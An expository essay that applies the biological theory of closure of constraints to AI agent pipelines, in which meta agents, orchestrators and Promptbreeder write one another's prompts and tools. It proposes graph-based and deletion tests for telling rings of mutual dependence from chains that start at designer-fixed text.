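# AI agents that write one another's prompts, tools and subagents, tested for closure of constraints

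## What closure of constraints requires and how to test a pipeline for it

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model reads and writes text, and some of what it writes requests an action, such as opening a file. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop. It supplies the model's prompt (the instructions the model receives before and during a task), carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results, until the task ends. The programs that the model can call, such as a file editor or a search function, are its tools. Developers often join several agents into a pipeline, in which an orchestrator divides the task, starts further agents (subagents, or workers), instructs each one and combines their results. Many pipelines also have an evaluator, the tests and scoring code that measure how well an agent did. The model is usually frozen, meaning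 that its learned weights do not change while the system runs.

In most pipelines the designer, meaning the people who set the system up, wrote every prompt and tool. In others the agents write some of them. For example, an orchestrator writes a worker's prompt, the worker programs a tool, and another agent later uses that tool to do its job. Describing such a system as one that builds itself covers two different arrangements. The agents' products may depend on one another in a ring, or they may form a chain that begins with a text the designer fixed at the start.

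A cell's enzymes, ribosomes and membrane exist only because other parts of the cell make and repair them. Theorists call this property closure of constraints. A rock lacks it, because its parts don't need the rest of the rock to go on existing. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) described organisms as sets of parts that each act as a constraint, depend on one another and together maintain themselves. Montévil and Mossio (2015) give the formal definitions in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*.

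Since Kant, and more explicitly since Jean Piaget in the 1960s, theorists had held that an organism is open to energy and matter but closed in its organisation. Montévil and Mossio thought the best-known version, the "autopoiesis" of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, left it unclear which items form the closed circle, so that an organism might be no different in principle from any other causal cycle. Robert Rosen located the circle in what he called efficient causes, but they found his account too abstract to guide experiments. They wanted a version that would let researchers identify which items in a system belong to the circle.

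### Constraints and processes

In their vocabulary, a process is any change that alters, consumes or produces something, and A → B denotes a process in which A becomes B. An item C is a constraint on that process over a time scale τ if B is different with C acting than without it, and the features of C that make this difference remain unchanged through the process over τ.

Blood vessels meet both conditions for oxygen transport. They channel oxygen to the neighbourhood of every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and their shape stays the same during the time oxygen takes to get from the lungs to the cells. An enzyme likewise speeds up a reaction and ends it in its original configuration. It changes temporarily when it binds to the molecule it works on, but the definition concerns only the reaction as a whole. Over longer periods vessels grow and enzymes break down, so something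 is a constraint only on a particular process at a particular time scale.

An input is whatever the process uses up, and the same item can be an input in one description and a constraint in another. ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, is an input to a reaction that consumes its energy. But ATP is unchanged over the whole transfer of energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, so Montévil and Mossio count it as a constraint on the transfer. A chapter of *Biological Autonomy*, a book from the same year, describes the general contrast as one between an open regime of processes and a closed regime of constraints.

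A worker's prompt is a clear case of a constraint on the worker's run. Without it, the frozen model produces something else, and the run leaves the stored text unchanged. Because language models give varying outputs, the test has to compare the range of outputs with the prompt to the range without it. The definition allows this because it accepts probabilistic effects. A sentence in the prompt that makes no difference to the outputs is not a constraint, since Montévil and Mossio require a constraint to have an effect. A to-do list that the worker rewrites during a run is not a constraint on that run either, because it shapes the work but does not stay the same. Most tools also qualify as constraints. For example, a search program affects what an agent finds, and its code is the same after a thousand searches.

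### From dependence to closure

Constraints wear out over long enough periods, and something has to replace or repair them, which can make one constraint depend on another. C1 depends on C2 when C2 constrains a process that produces the features that let C1 act as a constraint. Montévil and Mossio add that these features "would not appear without this process".

Their example is the production of an enzyme. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, read a strand of messenger RNA and link amino acids in the order it specifies. This uses up neither the ribosomes nor the messenger RNA, and both affect what is made, so both are constraints on the production of the enzyme. The enzyme is in turn a constraint on the reaction it catalyses. It therefore depends on the ribosomes and the messenger RNA. These constraints act at different time scales, and the definition considers those scales together.

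Dependence is direct when no later production step comes between the generating constraint and the relevant feature of its product. In cells with a nucleus, after a new enzyme leaves the ribosome, other proteins act on it in a compartment called the endoplasmic reticulum, and this last step gives it the shape by which it catalyses. The enzyme's shape therefore depends only indirectly on the messenger RNA. The number of enzyme molecules depends on the messenger RNA directly, because translation itself helps to determine that number. One directly dependent feature is enough for the whole enzyme to count as directly dependent.

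The requirement of direct dependence excludes looser partnerships. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone depends on everyone else, but the hunting benefits no one until further steps are taken. Montévil and Mossio suggest that such a group falls short of full closure. They concede that they give no theoretical justification for requiring direct dependence, but they think the tight integration of organisms calls for it.

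*Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (Brown and Vittadello, 2024) recasts the theory in terms of graphs. It also considers only direct relations without arguing for the restriction, but it defines them differently, requiring two processes to overlap in space and time and physically interact. A tree that drops a seed therefore does not directly enable the plant that sprouts after the next rain. Similarly, a prompt that sits in a file for a week before any agent loads it would have no direct link to the run that wrote it. The link would be direct under the 2015 standard, as long as nobody reworked the prompt in between. The older standard suits pipelines better because their products sit in files most of the time.

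Montévil and Mossio call a set of constraints closed when it meets three conditions. Every member depends directly on at least one other member, every member helps, directly or indirectly, to produce at least one other member, and the set cannot be split into two sets that each meet the first two conditions on their own. They use "overall closure" for sets that meet the first two conditions, whether or not they meet the third, and "strict closure" for sets that meet all three. When they write just "closure", they mean strict closure.

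They illustrate the definition with a diagram of five constraints, C1 to C5. C2, C3 and C4 form the closed set because each depends on another constraint in the diagram for its production and helps to produce another. C1 is excluded because it doesn't help to produce any of the others, and C5 because none of the others helps to produce it.

C5 is an external constraint, meaning that it acts on the set but the set does not produce it. Montévil and Mossio write that closure always holds relative to surrounding conditions, which include external constraints, so they do not treat C5 as a flaw in the closure of the other three. In an AI pipeline, a text that the designer fixed at the top therefore does not by itself rule out closure. The frozen model and the evaluator don't rule it out either, even though no agent in the system made them and they may affect every step. The pipeline still has closure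 if a closed subset exists below these external constraints.

The same reasoning guards against drawing the boundary too wide. Montévil and Mossio include an external constraint only if it depends directly on a member of the set, and only if that dependence involves the features by which it constrains. For example, if agents add to an evaluator's log file with every run but leave its scoring code alone, the evaluator stays outside the set, because only the scoring code shapes their work.

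In a dependency graph, each constraint is a node, and an arrow runs from each constraint to those it helps to produce. Brown and Vittadello prove that every closed graph contains a cycle. Each member of a closed set has an arrow coming in from a member of the set, so we can always take another step backward along the arrows. Because the set is finite, this walk must eventually return to a node it has already visited. A pipeline whose graph has no cycle therefore cannot contain a closed set, so a search for closure can begin with a search for cycles.

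Brown and Vittadello call a closed graph "strict" only if it contains no smaller closed graph, and they show that only a single ring qualifies. This is narrower than Montévil and Mossio's third condition of 2015. Suppose an orchestrator's prompt and one worker's tool help to produce each other, and the same prompt and a second worker's tool do too. These form two rings that share the prompt. Each ring is closed on its own, so the whole fails Brown and Vittadello's test. It passes the 2015 condition because it can't be divided into two closed sets. Any division leaves one side with only one or both tools, and that side isn't closed because neither tool helps to produce the other. The 2015 condition also fits cells better, since many constraints in a cell depend on the same membrane and ribosomes, as Montévil and Mossio note.

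### Cycles that are not closure

Closure of constraints requires a loop in which each part lasts while it shapes how other material becomes the next part. In the water cycle, water rises from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs through springs and rivers back to the sea. Montévil and Mossio deny that this loop is closure of constraints. The cloud turns into the rain, rather than lasting and shaping how some other material becomes rain. The ground and the sun shape the cycle, and a description of it can treat them as external conditions. Brown and Vittadello put candles and tornadoes in the same class as the water cycle, as systems that close their processes without necessarily closing any constraints.

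Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) complain in *Genealogies of organizational closure* that writers often mistake feedback loops, recursive algorithms and biochemical cycles, among other things, for closure. Agent pipelines are full of feedback loops and recursive algorithms. If a writer agent drafts an article and a critic agent comments on it for twenty rounds, each draft leads to comments and the comments lead to the next draft, so a diagram of the texts is a ring. Yet the prompts that tell one agent to write and the other to criticise stay exactly as the designer left them. In terms of the water cycle, the texts correspond to the water, and the prompts to the ground and the sun.

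When a worker subagent looks into a question, it sends back a page of findings that the orchestrator merges into its answer. The findings affect the orchestrator's run as the A in A → B, the material that the run turns into an answer. Montévil and Mossio discuss this pattern in the abstract, with one process producing the input of the next and a separate constraint acting on each. The second process depends on the first, but the constraints do not depend on each other, because neither results from a process that the other shapes. In the pipeline, the worker's prompt shapes how the report is made and the orchestrator's prompt shapes how it is merged, but the worker's prompt has had no part in making the orchestrator's prompt.

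A report can sometimes be a constraint, because reading it does not destroy it, just as translation does not destroy messenger RNA. If a worker writes a style guide and the orchestrator uses it to write ten answers, the guide shapes all ten and remains unchanged. The guide is then a constraint on the answers, but an arrow runs back to the orchestrator only if the guide shapes a process that writes or repairs the orchestrator's own prompt or tools.

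Scholars disagree about whether the definition excludes enough simple systems. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that closure of constraints fits many things that nobody would call alive. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that Garson misreads the theory as a definition of life by necessary and sufficient conditions. Rider sees it as a deliberately general model that gives up some precision to cover many cases, and thinks biologists should judge it by the experiments it helps them design. Montévil and Mossio's 2015 paper partly supports this reading, since it states that a system can realise closure without being an organism. But if closure is that general, passing the test shows only that a pipeline's parts depend on one another in a certain way. Calling the pipeline alive or autonomous would require a further argument.

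### A worked pipeline

To see how the definitions apply, suppose a company uses agents to fix bugs in its software. The designer has written a text, D, that specifies how an orchestrator's prompt should look, and an agent follows D to write that prompt, O. One passage of O explains how to brief a worker. The orchestrator, prompted with O, writes a worker prompt, W. The worker, prompted with W, builds a tool, T, that searches the records of past jobs and lists the briefings that went wrong.

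Each of the first three texts is a constraint on the making of the next, because it affects the result and is unchanged by the process. The dependency graph is D → O → W → T. W depends directly on O, and T depends directly on W and indirectly on O. Although agents wrote three of the four items, no part of the graph is closed. In the set of O, W and T, O depends on no other member and T helps to produce none. Without T, W is the member that helps to produce no other. Adding D does not help, because the designer wrote it and nothing in the pipeline produces it.

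In a modified version of the pipeline, an agent rewrites O once a day. It still uses D as its guide, but it also runs T over the records and uses the results to revise the passage on briefing workers. This adds an arrow from T to O in the graph, so O now depends directly on T, T on W, and W on O. Each of the three helps to produce another, and dividing them would break the cycle. O, W and T therefore meet the formal conditions. D is outside the cycle, like C5, but still shapes every rewrite of O.

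Much hangs on where exactly T makes its difference. The passage on briefing is the part of O that shapes W, so T has to affect that passage. If the agent used T only to bring the headings of O up to date, and the headings had no effect on the writing of W, there would be no dependence between the constraints and no ring. The run that uses T must also be the last to produce the passage. If the designer rewrote it by hand every evening before the new O went into service, O would depend on T only indirectly, and the first condition of closure would fail. (The graph also gives O a single node although there is a new version every day. Whether successive versions are one constraint is a harder question for agents that rewrite themselves.)

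Montévil and Mossio also conclude from their definitions that every member of a closed set has two time scales, the one at which it acts and the one at which some process produces it. Suppose that writing W takes 1 minute, building T takes 60 minutes and rewriting O takes 5 minutes. O acts on the writing of W, so it acts at a scale of 1 minute, and its own production takes 5 minutes. The time scale is the pace of the process, not how long the process keeps recurring, so O still acts at a scale of 1 minute even if it stays in service all day and briefs a hundred workers.

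| Constraint | Process on which it acts | Scale at which it acts (minutes) | Scale of its production (minutes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | writing W | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| W | building T | 60 | 1 | +59 |
| T | rewriting O | 5 | 60 | −55 |

In a simple loop, the differences always add up to zero. Each constraint acts at the scale at which the next one comes into being, so the two middle columns hold the same figures in a different order. Unless all the differences are zero, at least one must therefore be positive and at least one negative. This explains why both signs occur, which Montévil and Mossio state as a general property of closure. The exception is a loop in which every process runs at the same pace.

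In their terms, a negative difference is slow dependence, because the process that produces the constraint is slower than the process it constrains. T and O are of this kind, and their stability is no puzzle, because something that changes very slowly seems to stand still beside something quick. W is a case of fast dependence, since it takes a minute to write and then has to constrain an hour's work. The biological example is alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that acts on the hardening of bone, which is slower than the production of the enzyme. In such cases the fast process has to deliver a steady result throughout the longer period. The orchestrator could write sixty versions of W while a worker builds one T. If the harness swapped in each new version as it arrived, and the versions had different instructions about what to build, W would change during the hour and would no longer be a constraint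 on the building of T. Holding the prompt fixed until the build is over avoids the problem.

However, the signs cannot prove closure, because a chain can also have both. In the first version of the pipeline, W already scores +59, and another prompt further along could easily score below zero.

### The deletion test

Each arrow in a dependency graph represents a dependence, which by definition means that the relevant features of the product would not appear without the process that the generating constraint shapes. A researcher can therefore test the arrows by removing a constraint, keeping it out, and seeing whether the others still come into being. Brown and Vittadello check each arrow in their graphs this way, one hypothetical removal at a time.

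The results below assume that the invented pipeline's harness deletes every version of O, W and T after a few days, so the system needs new ones to keep running.

| Item kept out | What the chain still produces | What the ring still produces |
|---|---|---|
| D | nothing | nothing |
| O | nothing | nothing |
| W | O | nothing, once the current O expires |
| T | O and W | nothing, once the current O and W expire |

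The chain and the ring differ in the rows for W and T. When an item is missing from the chain, everything above it keeps working, but in the ring the loss spreads to every item. The two don't differ in the row for D, as expected, because both pipelines need the designer's text, just as a cell needs its surroundings.

A weaker test, easily mistaken for this one, is to delete a single item and see whether the system makes it again. In both the ring and the chain, O, W and T each come back after a single deletion, and D does not. In the chain, D yields a new O, O a new W and W a new T. Regrowth therefore shows that agents produce the item, but not whether the items need one another. Deleting O, W and T all at once distinguishes the two systems. The chain grows back from D, but the ring does not grow back, because rewriting O takes T, building T takes W and writing W takes O. Somebody has to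 put one of the three back by hand, just as somebody had to supply a first version when the pipeline started.

Much here depends on the assumption that old versions expire. Brown and Vittadello meet the same problem in a network of three chemical reactions. If a product breaks down quickly, the reaction that makes it has to keep running for the next reaction to continue, but if the product is stable and the system has built up a stock, the next reaction may continue after the first stops. They draw their arrows assuming that products break down quickly. A saved file is a stock that need never run out, and whether stored text decays in any relevant sense is a separate dispute. A tester can at least remove the copies along with the original.

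Fallbacks are a more ordinary problem. Suppose the harness restores the designer's first version of O whenever a rewrite fails, so a version of O exists even without T. If this default can still brief a worker well enough to get W written and T built, then T improves O but isn't necessary for it, and the tester has to remove the arrow from T to O, at least for the features the default already has. Redundant tools can cause the opposite error. If two tools can each do T's job, removing either one changes nothing, so a tester who removes them one at a time will miss a dependence that appears only when both are removed.

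For reasons like these, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, treat closure as a hypothesis about a particular model of a system and hold that no single intervention can decide it. Their six-step workflow for testing it starts from a declared target and centres on a graph of candidate constraints. The researcher interrupts these constraints to see whether the system regenerates them, then rates the evidence for each from 0 to 1 and reports all the ratings instead of one total. A constraint rates well if it matters to what the system does, if the system regenerates it, and if the experimenter or the environment does not keep supplying it. The fallback copy of O does not meet the last criterion.

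They also look for two kinds of damage when an indispensable constraint is missing, one to the performance that interests the researcher and the other to the regeneration of the other constraints. AI researchers regularly test for damage to performance with ablation studies, in which they remove a part and measure how far the score falls. If the pipeline repaired fewer faults after T was removed, that would show that T is useful, but not whether the pipeline could still write O.

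The results can also depend on how the researcher divides the system into parts. Brown and Vittadello find no cycle when they draw their three reactions as separate nodes, but a cycle appears when they merge two of the reactions into one node. They regard this as an advantage because it lets them compare different views of one system, but it is a hazard for someone testing a pipeline. In the chain, O leads to W and W leads to T. If a tester merges O and T into a single node labelled "files that agents wrote", the files help to produce W and W helps to produce the files. The diagram now shows a cycle, although the pipeline hasn't changed. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask that a claim of closure hold across reasonable ways of dividing the system. This one fails when O and T are separate nodes, because the run that W shapes builds T and never touches O.

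## Meta agents and orchestrators that write the other agents

In most systems where agents write prompts or tools for other agents, one agent writes and the rest use what it wrote. The writer is either a meta agent, whose task is to create or modify agents, or an orchestrator. Meta agents usually work at design time, before anyone uses the agents they make, whereas orchestrators write at run time, while a user waits for an answer.

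In both arrangements, arrows run from the writer's prompt to the other agents' prompts and tools, but that isn't enough for closure. Either the other agents must produce something that helps make or repair what the writer works with, or their prompts and tools must produce one another without the writer.

### Meta Agent Search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) treats agent design as a search with three parts: the range of agents the method can express, the procedure for exploring that range, and the evaluator that scores each candidate. Most earlier methods varied the wording of prompts and left the rest of the agent alone. Hu and colleagues let a meta agent write the whole agent as a Python program, which can contain prompts, tool calls and any order of steps.

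Meta Agent Search usually begins with an archive of agents that people designed. One, for example, has the model reason step by step before it answers, and another has several models debate. The meta agent reads the archived programs and their scores, describes an idea for a new agent and writes its program. It then reviews its draft twice, first for novelty and mistakes and then against a list of common programming errors. The harness runs the new agent on validation questions. If the program crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and has up to five attempts to fix the program. Finally the harness adds the program and its score to the archive, and the next round begins.

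The designers wrote just under 100 lines of code in advance for routine jobs such as calling a model, so the meta agent only has to write one function, which takes in a question and returns an answer. They also wrote the meta agent's main prompt, in which they describe the benchmark and tell the model to look through the archive for "insights, lessons, or stepping stones". The wording of this prompt stays the same in every round, and only the archive that the harness pastes into it grows.

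The meta agent ran on GPT-4, and the agents it wrote ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. After 30 rounds, its best agent scored 79.4 on DROP, a reading test, while the best human design scored 65.8. On MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, the best agent solved 53.4% and the best human design 39.0%. The gains on science and general-knowledge questions were only 3 to 4 points. The advantage may also depend on the model. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) reprints a comparison by the developers of AFlow, a rival method, in which all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2 over six benchmarks, while a single plain request to the model averaged 72.8.

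In the dependency graph, P is the designers' prompt and code, L is the library of human designs that the archive starts with, and A1, A2 and A3 are the first three agents the meta agent writes.

```
P  → A1, A2, A3
L  → A1, A2, A3
A1 → A2, A3
A2 → A3
```

A1 has arrows to A2 and A3 because the meta agent reads A1's program before writing them, and reading leaves the program unchanged. Hu and colleagues give some evidence for such arrows. They ran the search on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The best agent the search found used an elaborate procedure to criticise its own answers, and they traced the parts of that procedure to agents from rounds 5, 11 and 12. However, they inferred this by following the search as it ran, and did not rerun it without those agents.

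Even if every arrow is correct, the graph has no cycle. The harness adds agents to the archive and never rewrites one, so a later agent cannot help to produce an earlier one. A running agent also answers benchmark questions and gets a score, but it designs nothing. It affects A2 or A3 only because the meta agent reads its program and score.

One could object that the meta agent's full prompt, including the archive, should be a single node. The graph then has a cycle, because each new agent helps make the next version of the prompt, which helps make the next agent. The order of events can't rule this out, since the ring in the worked pipeline also consisted of successive versions, with a new orchestrator's prompt every day. But in that pipeline no agent could rewrite the orchestrator's prompt without the tool. It is much less clear that the meta agent needs its earlier designs to write new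 ones. One could test this by keeping those designs out of its prompt and seeing what it produces.

### When the meta agent cannot see its earlier designs

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, ran this experiment to answer a different question, whether a meta agent learns from its past designs. They followed Hu and colleagues' set-up, with gpt-4o writing agents that ran on gpt-3.5, a library of seven human designs and 30 rounds of search. They then varied what they showed the meta agent in each round. In the first condition they showed it the library and everything it had designed so far, in the second only the library, and in the third the seven highest-scoring agents to date, whether from the library or its own designs.

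El and colleagues ran each condition three times on four benchmarks, including MMLU (questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They chose the agent that scored best on one set of questions and tested it on another set. The table gives the average test scores, with the best agent from the library for comparison.

| What the meta agent saw | DROP | MGSM | MMLU | GPQA | Average |
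|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (best library agent, no search) | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| Library and all earlier designs | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| Library only | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| Seven best agents so far | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

The meta agent still produced agents without access to its own designs, and the best of them did better on average than the best it produced with access to the whole archive. So A3 does not depend on A1 and A2, at least for the general ability to answer benchmark questions. The cycle between the prompt and the agents also fails, because the part of the prompt that the designers wrote is enough to produce working agents.

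The archive may still be a constraint on the making of new agents, even though they don't depend on it, because making them worse would also count as an effect. But the evidence that it makes them worse is fairly weak. The full archive lowered scores by 10.6 points on MGSM but by less than 2 on each of the other benchmarks, and MGSM scores varied by several points between runs.

The products would most likely become necessary in the third condition, if in any, because good new designs gradually replace the human ones in the prompt. El and colleagues conclude that this selection improves the search. On the questions they used to choose agents, the 15 best averaged 53.1, compared with 51.2 when the meta agent saw only the library. That advantage disappears on the test questions (55.2 against 55.9), and three runs are too few to separate such close averages. A fixed set of human examples seems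 to have worked about as well as a changing set that the meta agent helped to write.

The library-only condition had other advantages. The cost of writing each new agent stayed level with the library alone, but rose with the full archive because the growing archive lengthened the prompt. For 95.9% of the questions, at least one of the 90 agents from the three library-only runs was right, compared with 94.2% with the full archive. The library-only condition was also the only one in which an agent recovered the cost of designing it, which happened on DROP and MMLU after about 15,000 questions.

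These results come from models that are now old, and a current model might get more out of a long archive. To show this, the meta agent would have to use the archive to write agents that it can't write without it. Higher scores alone wouldn't be enough. The experiment also leaves one dependency untested, because every search started with the library in place.

The meta agent receives the archive only as a set of examples, and the instructions around them never change. Hu and colleagues point out that the meta agent is an agent too, so the same search could improve it, but they leave this to future work. Researchers have since built systems that improve the meta agent this way, and have compared one of them with a version whose meta agent stayed fixed.

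### Meta agents that test and repair what they build

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent learns little about a design beyond its score. Hu and colleagues suggested that it could also read the logs of each run to see what went wrong. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a meta agent that does this, on a platform for building agents called the Confucius SDK.

A developer describes the agent they want in ordinary language. The meta agent replies with a form for details such as which tools to attach and which tests to use. Once the developer confirms the specification, the meta agent writes the new agent's prompts and settings and connects the tools. It then runs the new agent on the test tasks, reads the outputs and logs, and proposes changes to the prompts, the tool settings or the code around the tools. It repeats this cycle until the new agent reaches its targets.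 Wong and colleagues used the meta agent to make the Confucius Code Agent, which works on large software projects.

One text the meta agent refined is an error message. To edit a file, the coding agent quotes the passage it wants to replace, and the edit fails if the quotation isn't exact. The refined message shows the closest passage in the file and how it differs from the quotation. It also instructs the agent to correct the quotation and not to use workarounds, such as creating a new file to replace the old one. The message is a good example of a constraint written by an agent, because it changes what the coding agent does after a failed edit, while its wording stays the same however many edits fail.

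Wong and colleagues also tested the coding agent on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. It solved 51.0% with the refined tools and 44.0% with simple versions, so the meta agent's work improves the coding agent's performance. The experiment doesn't test whether the coding agent also modifies the meta agent, because the coding agent's edits go into other people's software. The meta agent uses the test logs as material for its next round of changes, much as an orchestrator uses a worker's report, but the logs don't change its own prompt.

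Xu and Tai's Meta-Agent builds a new team of agents for every task. A planner divides the task into a few parts and specifies each agent's role, tools, input and output formats, and the criteria its output must meet. The system looks up relevant documentation on the web, writes each agent's prompt and tool settings, and checks them before use, partly by having a model simulate the agent on sample inputs. When the task was to complete a Python function, the planner specified one agent to analyse the requirements, one to choose an algorithm, one to write the code and one to check it.

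Xu and Tai arrange each team in an acyclic graph, but this does not by itself rule out closure. The arrows in that graph show which agent receives whose output as input to its work. The dependency graph has different arrows, which run from the planner's prompt to each specification, and from each specification to an agent's prompt and tool settings. The dependency graph branches out from texts that the designers fixed, and it could loop back only through the system's response to failures.

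That response has three levels. If an agent made a mistake despite good inputs, the system reruns it with comments. If the mistake came from an agent earlier in the sequence, the system reruns that agent first. If the task was badly divided, the system returns to the construction stage and rewrites part of the team. The old prompts then play some part in making their replacements, because they shaped the outputs that exposed the flaw. But the planner doesn't need the old prompts, since it wrote the first team without a failed one to learn from. Its own prompt also stays the same throughout.

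Xu and Tai call the whole arrangement a "closed-loop system" in the engineering sense, meaning that it measures its own output and corrects it. Parts can form such a loop without making one another, as a thermostat and a heater do.

In single runs on six benchmarks, the system averaged 82.7, compared with 80.3 for AFlow. When it did not verify newly built agents, its score on DROP fell from 82.7 to 75.6. That is a large loss, but the system was still producing agents that work, so the check improves the prompts but isn't needed to produce them.

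### Orchestrators that write instructions during a task

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a run-time system in which a lead agent coordinates the research and delegates parts of it to subagents that work in parallel. The lead agent writes the instructions for each part, so most of what distinguishes one subagent from another comes from the lead agent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's internal tests, this combination did 90.2% better than a single agent using Opus 4.

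Let G be the lead agent's prompt, which the designers wrote, and let I1, I2 and I3 be the instructions for three subagents. In the simplest case, the graph has only an arrow from G to each of the three. The lead agent uses the subagents' reports to write its answer. The graph becomes deeper if the lead agent reads the first report, R1, before writing instructions, I4, for a fourth subagent.

```
G  → I1, I2, I3, I4
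I1 → R1
R1 → I4
```

Here a subagent's product does help make another subagent's instructions. R1 affects what the lead agent writes in I4, and the lead agent can consult R1 without changing it. But I4 comes too late to affect I1, which has already been used. If somebody deleted all the instructions and the report, the lead agent could write them again from G and the user's question, which is how a chain behaves. A ring would need some product to last beyond its first use, so that later work could revise it and the revised version could shape further work. Instructions for a single assignment don't last that long unless the harness saves them.

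The tasks that suit these systems also make mutual dependence unlikely, because each subagent needs little from the others. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that multi-agent systems did best on valuable tasks that split into parallel parts, and that work with many dependencies between agents was a poor fit for them at the time. It said that coding, for example, splits less easily than research.

### Tool descriptions as a way back to the writer

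A tool's description is the text that tells a model what the tool does and how to call it. It usually stays the same from one task to the next, and an orchestrator may read it before writing a subagent's instructions. An agent that rewrites the description can therefore affect those instructions. Anthropic built agents that tested tools and rewrote flawed descriptions. Agents that used the new descriptions finished their tasks in 40% less time.

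Suppose a tester with instructions t rewrites a tool description d, and the lead agent then reads d and writes a subagent's instructions i. The graph is t → d → i. The arrow from t to d is sound because the new wording wouldn't exist without the tester's run. The arrow from d to i is plausible because a lead agent that knows what a tool can do may assign the work differently. To make a ring, i would have to help produce t or d. If the engineers wrote t themselves, the graph is another chain that starts from the designer's text.

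A small change would turn it into a cycle. If the lead agent could start the tester itself and read d before writing t, each text would help to produce the other. Agents would have written both texts, and both would last long enough to act as constraints. This comes closer to closure than any other arrangement in these design-time and run-time systems.

Again, it is unclear whether each text depends on the other. Anthropic's testers started from flawed descriptions and produced better ones, so an agent can write a good description without starting from one. The flawed original plays the same role as a default prompt the harness can fall back on. A researcher could test whether the lead agent needs any description at all by removing both d and the original. If the lead agent could still brief a tester, and the tester could work out what the tool does by trying it, then t would not depend on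 d and there would be no ring. The 40% saving doesn't help answer this, because it measures how quickly agents work with the new description.

The Confucius platform offers a similar possibility. Its tools are modules, and Wong and colleagues say an improvement to one carries over to every agent on the platform. If the meta agent used the editor whose error message it had refined, the new message would affect how it made later changes. But every member of a closed set has to depend on another member, so an editor that only helped improve itself would not be enough. Two tools could meet this condition if the meta agent used the editor to revise the command-line tool, and used the command-line tool to run the tests that led to the next revision of the editor.

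The simple versions of the tools again count against closure. The coding agent solved 44.0% of its tasks with them, so they could already edit files and run commands. A meta agent with the same simple tools could presumably revise both of them, though less well. The refined tools would then make refinement faster or better, but would not be necessary for it.

A defender of the loop could choose a narrower feature, perhaps a warning in the tenth version of a description that no tester working from the first version would have discovered. Montévil and Mossio require only one directly dependent feature, so this warning could be enough to give d an arrow from t. But the cycle closes only if the warning changes how the lead agent writes t, and the changed part of t is what leads the tester to the next discovery.

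A researcher could test this by running the system for many rounds in two versions, one in which the lead agent reads each new description and one in which it always reads the original. If testers in the second version never reached the later discoveries, that would be good evidence of dependence. El and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between the fixed library and the seven best designs, and the meta agent did as well on the test questions with the fixed library.

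## Promptbreeder, where prompts rewrite prompts

In Meta Agent Search, the meta agent writes new agents, but nothing rewrites the meta agent's own instructions. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, also has a model rewrite the instructions it uses to write prompts. The system has no tools or orchestrator, only a frozen model and a population of prompts, so it is easy to trace which text produces which and where the writing starts.

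In a method called Automatic Prompt Engineer, a model rewrites prompts by following one fixed instruction. Its developers had found that quality levelled off after about three rounds. Fernando and colleagues hoped to get further with a more varied population of prompts and with rewriting instructions that change along the way.

### How the prompts evolve

A task prompt, P, is text that the model reads along with a question, such as "Let's think step by step". A mutation prompt, M, is an instruction for changing a task prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The harness joins the two texts and gives them to the model, which writes a new task prompt:

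P′ = LLM(M + P)

One level up, a hyper-mutation prompt, H, tells the model to change a mutation prompt:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is a sentence that the designers wrote: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". Nothing in the system ever changes it.

The population has 50 units, each usually with two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The model uses one task prompt to work through a question and the other to give the final answer. It writes the initial task prompts from a description of the problem, a mutation prompt and a "thinking style", which is a general hint about solving problems. The harness picks the mutation prompt and the thinking style at random from lists of 56 and 39.

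The harness then repeatedly picks two units and scores each on 100 training questions. It copies the better unit over the worse one and changes the copy with one of nine operators, chosen at random. The table lists the main operators and how often each produced a unit better than its parent in a run on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Operator | What the model reads | What it writes | Improved on the parent |
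|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order hyper-mutation | problem description and a thinking style | mutation prompt | 42% |
| Lineage-based | the best past task prompts in the unit's ancestry | task prompt | 26% |
| First-order hyper-mutation | H and an old mutation prompt | mutation prompt | 23% |
| Ranked list | a mutation prompt and the population's task prompts, worst to best | task prompt | 12.7% |
| Direct | a mutation prompt and a task prompt, or the problem description and "A list of 100 hints:" | task prompt | 12% |
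| Unranked list | the population's task prompts in random order | task prompt | 10.7% |
| Lamarckian | worked answers that turned out correct | task prompt | 6.3% |

After either kind of hyper-mutation, the model immediately applies the new mutation prompt to the unit's task prompts, so the unit's next score depends partly on how good the new mutation prompt is.

With Google's PaLM 2-L model, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K. OPRO, a rival method with a single fixed mutation prompt, had reached 80.2%, and the best version of a hand-written prompt called Plan-and-Solve scored 60.5%. On a test of recognising hate speech, Promptbreeder scored 89%, compared with 80% for a simple hand-written prompt. The winning prompt for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. These results are now mostly of historical interest and partly reflect how sensitive the models of 2023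 were to wording.

### Which arrows return

In the graph below, each node is a kind of text. D is the problem description, S stands for the designers' lists of thinking styles and starting mutation prompts, and W is a worked answer.

```
D → M, P
S → M, P
H → M
M → M, P
P → P, W
W → P
```

No arrow leads to D, S or H, and the evaluator also stays outside. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that Promptbreeder produces new ways of making variants but not of scoring them.

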